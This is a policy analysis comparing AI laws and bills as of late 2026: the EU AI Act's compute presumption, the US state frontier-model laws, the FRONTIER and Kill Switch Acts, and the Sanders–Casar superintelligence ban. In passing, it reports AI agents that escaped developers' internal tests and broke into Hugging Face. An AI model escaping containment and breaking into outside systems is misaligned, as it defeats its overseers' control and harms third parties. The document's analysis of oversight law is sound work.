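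The lower threshold would also cover large biological models that are harmless, but reporting is a fairly light duty. The threshold's gaps are more serious. Urbina and colleagues' software was trained on chemical data and surely used far less than 10^23 FLOP, so the order wouldn't have applied to it. AISI found that further training can undo a developer's removal of dangerous training data, and this further training might also need little compute. Testing what a tool can do would cover these cases better.

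### Adding reach

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes using reach to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. Reach is the number of people who directly interact with a model. The EU AI Act already provides a legal basis for this proposal, because it links systemic risk to both capability and reach. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users there.

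Röttger and colleagues' main concern is bias. A chatbot might consistently favour one side of a political argument or repeat a stereotype. One slanted answer hardly matters, but if 20 million people use the chatbot and it changes the opinion of one in 1,000, that is 20,000 people. The model needn't be especially capable for this to happen. They don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they believe the harms from it are almost certainly happening already.

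Röttger and colleagues would have each company that offers a model report how many of its users sent the model more than a set number of requests that month. The regulator would add up the figures from all companies offering the same model. Companies with only a few users wouldn't have to report, and reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. They reject downloads as a measure because downloads don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because most people don't know which version they are using.

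Classifying by reach would put the popular chatbot in a higher tier, but that tier's duties might not fit it well. Röttger and colleagues found that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for these models concentrated on dangers from the most advanced capabilities. They still thought that most of its obligations were general enough to cover bias. For example, a developer could include bias tests in its required risk report.

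A reach criterion wouldn't help with welfare scoring. Röttger and colleagues don't count people who only receive automated decisions, because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of the major models. The Dutch model selected the files of roughly 80,000 people for childcare or rent checks, but none of those people would count because they never interacted with it. Extending the criterion to narrow systems would make matters worse, since a chess program with millions of players could move up a tier while the scoring model stayed where it was.

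A legislator could instead regulate any system that helps decide the income, housing or work of at least a set number of people. That rule would cover the Dutch model, but it would sort AI mainly by use.

### Letting developers rebut the tier

A rebuttable presumption could move a harmless system to a lower tier, which none of the other changes does. The chess engine would be an easy case, because its developers could show that it can only analyse chess positions and has no access to anything else. A general exemption for programs confined to games would take even less work, since volunteer developers would not have to apply for it.

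The recipe website's owner could show that visitors can submit only recipes and receive only one of three labels. That evidence should free the website from most duties, while Astra would remain in its high tier. If the owner later added a chat window, the evidence would no longer hold and the website would need a new assessment.

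## How laws combine capability and use, and what each tier requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and treats it as a systemic risk unless the developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. This rebuttable presumption is the closest that any major law in force comes to "high-risk by default", though the Act uses the term "high-risk" for something else.

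### One model under the EU AI Act

Suppose a developer plans to train a general model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it in Europe. On 1 March it finishes reserving the chips, so it knows the model will pass the threshold. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will, so the deadline is 15 March, even if training lasts until the autumn. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that the deadline is this early because developers have to allocate computing power well in advance.

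The developer can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments don't convince the Commission, the model stays in the class, so the developer bears the burden of proof. But in March the developer has no finished model to test and can only forecast. Its best evidence might be that the training went badly and the model is far behind its rivals, but it won't know that for months.

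Under Article 51, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but it has to show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, tools and number of users. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects a concrete risk at EU level, for example because a small distilled model has proved very good at breaking into networks. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

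All developers of general-purpose models must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, respect copyright and summarise the training data, though open-source models are exempt from some of this. The European Commission lists additional duties for models with systemic risk: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattacks. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the evaluation must include attempts to make the model misbehave and take place before the model first goes on sale. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to train or sell the model.

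Steptoe says the developer can use its own testers or independent ones. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told journalists in November 2026 that developers of very capable models have to use outside experts. She may have meant the EU's voluntary code of practice, signed by both OpenAI and Anthropic, which calls for more outside testing than the Act does.

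### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties for general-purpose models in their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

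The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, Epoch had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, or roughly one per employee. If Kumar and Manning's forecast of 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028 is right, a unit of the same size would have about three to nine models per employee.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the agents that had escaped from their tests, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She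 said investigations were possible.

It isn't clear whether the Act covers those incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* disagrees, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market.

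If the experts are right, the Act has a serious gap. A developer must tell the Commission about a powerful model before training ends, but some duties might not apply until the model is on sale. A company that used such a model only internally might never have to meet them, although an unreleased model can do as much damage as a released one if it gets out.

### The same model in a hiring tool

Suppose a software company builds a tool on this model to rank job applications. Employment is one of the sensitive areas in Annex III, and ranking applicants involves profiling them, so the tool is a high-risk system. The software company takes on the usual duties of a high-risk provider and can carry out the conformity assessment itself. Employers that use the tool must tell applicants so and assign competent people to oversee it.

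The software company would have the same duties if it had built the tool on a tiny model. The developer's duties depend on the model's systemic risk, and would be the same if nobody had used the model for hiring. The European Commission defines systemic risks as large-scale harms from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. Wrongly rejecting an applicant isn't a harm of that kind, however serious it is for her.

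The Act therefore differs slightly from the weak form of the claim about capability, because it applies both sets of duties at once and divides them between companies. This solves the problem of the recipe website, whose owner doesn't take on the developer's duties just by using a powerful model.

The EU currently enforces the capability-based part of its law, but most of the use-based part, for which the law is famous, does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, someone rejected by the hiring tool has to rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law.

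The Act's outright bans are an exception because they depend mainly on what a system does to people. The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it covers "nudification" apps and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on systemic risk. A nudification app may run on a weak model, so no capability tier would single it out.

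### California, New York, Illinois and South Korea

California's SB 53 regulates AI developers according to their training compute and revenue. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

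New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to follow California's approach, but the act gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes on the safety of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones.

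These laws don't presume that a large model is dangerous or make its developer prove that it is safe. California's law mostly requires the developer to write its own rules and follow them, and the state has to prove a violation. This makes voluntary policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework enforceable in court, but it also gives companies a reason to promise very little, since fewer commitments leave them less to violate.

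The state laws also cover smaller disasters than company policies do. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that did $5 billion of damage would meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's, so the company has to look for risks that its own policy leaves out.

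South Korea's AI Basic Act has two tracks, like the EU's law. Developers of models that meet the 10^26 threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and companies whose AI makes important decisions in fields such as hiring, lending and health care have separate duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), far below the EU's maximum, and the government planned to impose no fines for at least the first year.

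Utah's HB 286 would have combined compute, revenue and reach in one bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have applied to the same large developers as SB 53 and required a child protection plan for chatbots that minors might use and that had at least a million monthly users. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it.

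American laws based on use have also weakened. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, a broad use-based law, with one that mainly requires notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports a privacy group's complaint that the change removed many safety and testing requirements. The recent state laws on advanced models therefore don't supplement strong use-based rules in the way supporters of the weak form would want.

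### The federal FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives. The bill would set obligations according to the compute used to train a model and the size of the company behind it, as this table shows. The company's figures cover the previous 36 months. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, incorrectly writes that the obligations would depend on what a system can do.

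| Tier | Trigger | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large | Also revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Pay a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety continuously |

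For the top tier, that organisation would judge whether the company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition is permissive. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because its expected damage would be $20 billion. A limit on risk alone, like those in nuclear safety, might well prohibit it.

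An assessor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to offset this with conflict-of-interest rules and the threat that the assessor will lose its licence. If a model it had approved turned out not to meet the standard, the assessor could keep its licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer had ignored it.

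The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a fresh finding. If the developer objected, the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. The EU instead puts the burden on the developer, which has to argue that its model doesn't belong in the regulated class once it crosses the threshold. But suspending a model is much more drastic than imposing the duties that follow from the EU's presumption, so it is reasonable to require more evidence for it.

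The bill lets officials raise its compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them, even though they would have to consider gains in efficiency and set the thresholds to cover the developers whose work poses catastrophic risk. If better training methods made a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as today's largest ones, officials couldn't lower the compute threshold to include it.

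In its July version, the bill would also have stopped states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting for advanced models, which is most of what SB 53 does. The industry wants a single set of national rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites a trade association's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on the association's assumption that AI would be adopted faster. The estimate is of little use for judging a law that affects only a handful of developers.

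On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the revision would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build new models, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. She hasn't released the full text. Congress had passed neither version by early December, and any bill it doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

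### Regulating the company instead of the model

The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate each large AI developer as a whole company, much as bank supervisors examine a whole bank and don't license each loan. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this makes evasion harder and focuses regulation on how the company behaves. Much of the risk depends on that behavior, for example how well the company guards its models against theft and what it lets them do internally before release.

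The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because OpenAI's containment was at fault as much as any one model. A duty to run tests safely would have applied regardless of whether the model was on the market or how much compute OpenAI had used to train it.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), also before the House, focuses on products. It would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in.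 Because of its focus on products, the bill would probably not have covered that break-in, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

Supporters also like company-based rules because they spare start-ups. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Franklin praises the FRONTIER Act for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving smaller innovators alone.

Triggers based on a company's size miss small companies that adapt someone else's published model. The FRONTIER Act could also miss a well-funded laboratory, because its upper tiers require both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion of investors' money but earned only $30 million in three years would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework, even if it were building the most capable model in the world. Legislators could fix this by dropping the revenue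 test, since the $1 billion spending test already excludes ordinary start-ups.

Spending is also a crude measure of danger. The bill counts money spent on security and safety testing as AI spending, so a cautious company could reach a higher tier before a reckless one. A company might also spend billions on self-driving cars without building anything that could help a terrorist. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of the second problem by also requiring a model above 10^26 operations. Using both triggers seems better than using either alone, because compute identifies the companies that build advanced general models, and spending sorts those companies by how much regulatory burden they can bear.

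### A pause and a permanent ban

The Sanders–Casar bill is the strictest of these measures, combining a permanent ban on superintelligence with an immediate pause on other advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, as reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The EU presumes systemic risk at the same threshold, but requires evaluations and incident reports rather than a pause.

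The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies that build or sell advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. According to the Los Angeles Times, each advanced system would also need federal approval before release. The charter is a form of company-based regulation, while the approval requirement would reverse the burden of proof, as the Future of Life Institute's tiers would.

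The pause has no fixed end date. An administration that opposed AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one that favored AI could write weak rules quickly. Even a willing government might need years, since experienced evaluators are scarce and AI companies can pay them far more. A deadline, or a rule that let work resume in stages, would make the pause harder to abuse.

The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". It would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The bill's vague definition of superintelligence is a bigger problem because the penalties are so severe.

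Some people in the industry support the bill anyway. The Los Angeles Times quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

Many more people have supported a conditional ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

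The statement's ban could be lifted if its conditions were met, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban is permanent. Even if researchers solved the problem of control, Congress would have to repeal the permanent ban before anyone could use their solution. The statement's conditions would be hard to write into law, though, because a statute would have to specify which scientists' agreement counts and how many of them may dissent. Someone who thinks superintelligence can never be safe would probably prefer the permanent ban.

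### The White House and the voluntary accord

President Trump rejects both a pause and a ban. Common Dreams reports that he told the UN General Assembly in September 2026, "We will only encourage superintelligence", and said he didn't want to stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that he also called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax" and suggested that the regulation AI leaders were asking for could bankrupt them.

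The economic argument is serious because a long pause could cost far more than any testing duty. But it is no rebuttal to people who think the chance of catastrophe is high, and calling the danger a hoax isn't evidence that the chance is low. The industry leaders' requests for regulation are also hard to interpret, since the leaders might sincerely fear the technology or might hope that regulation would hold back their competitors.

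Opponents of a ban also argue that it would let China take the lead. Sanders and Casar respond that the United States should seek international agreements and use export controls in the meantime. Those controls would have to become much tighter. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

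The White House prefers voluntary measures. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes a June 2026 executive order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

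Some of these commitments resemble duties in the FRONTIER Act. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and only the companies that signed it have made commitments. The accord also has no threshold, so it doesn't distinguish between a company's most dangerous model and its spam filter. It may still be useful if the companies carry it out, because auditors would gain experience that a later law could draw on.

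The November elections changed the odds for all the federal bills. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take up to 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic Party would need Republican support. The Sanders–Casar bill was still in committee in early December. Like the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, it will need a sponsor to reintroduce it in January.

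### Triggers, burdens of proof and ways out

| Measure and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Who must prove what | Main duties | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk (in force) | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Above the threshold, the developer must show that the model poses no systemic risk; below it, the Commission must justify designation | Evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Rebut the presumption, or seek reassessment after designation |
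| EU, high-risk hiring tool (from December 2027) | Intended purpose | The provider must show that the tool meets the requirements | Risk management, data quality, records, human oversight | Exemption for minor tasks, but not for profiling |
| California SB 53 (in force) and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | The state must prove a violation | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Stay below the thresholds |
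| South Korea (in force) | 10^26 FLOP, or a high-impact use | The company must document how it manages risks | Assess and reduce risks | Fall outside both categories |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee, under revision) | More than 10^26 operations, then revenue and AI spending | The Secretary of Commerce must justify an emergency order | Reports, framework, audits, outside assessment | Stay below the thresholds; emergency orders expire |
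| Sanders–Casar pause and charter (in committee) | At least 10^25 operations | The developer must satisfy the new department | Stop work, then obtain a charter and approval | Approval under the new rules |
| Sanders–Casar ban (in committee) | Meeting the definition of superintelligence | The government must prove a violation | Do not develop or deploy | None, unless Congress repeals the law |
| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | A company's signature | Nobody has to prove anything in court | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Stop complying |
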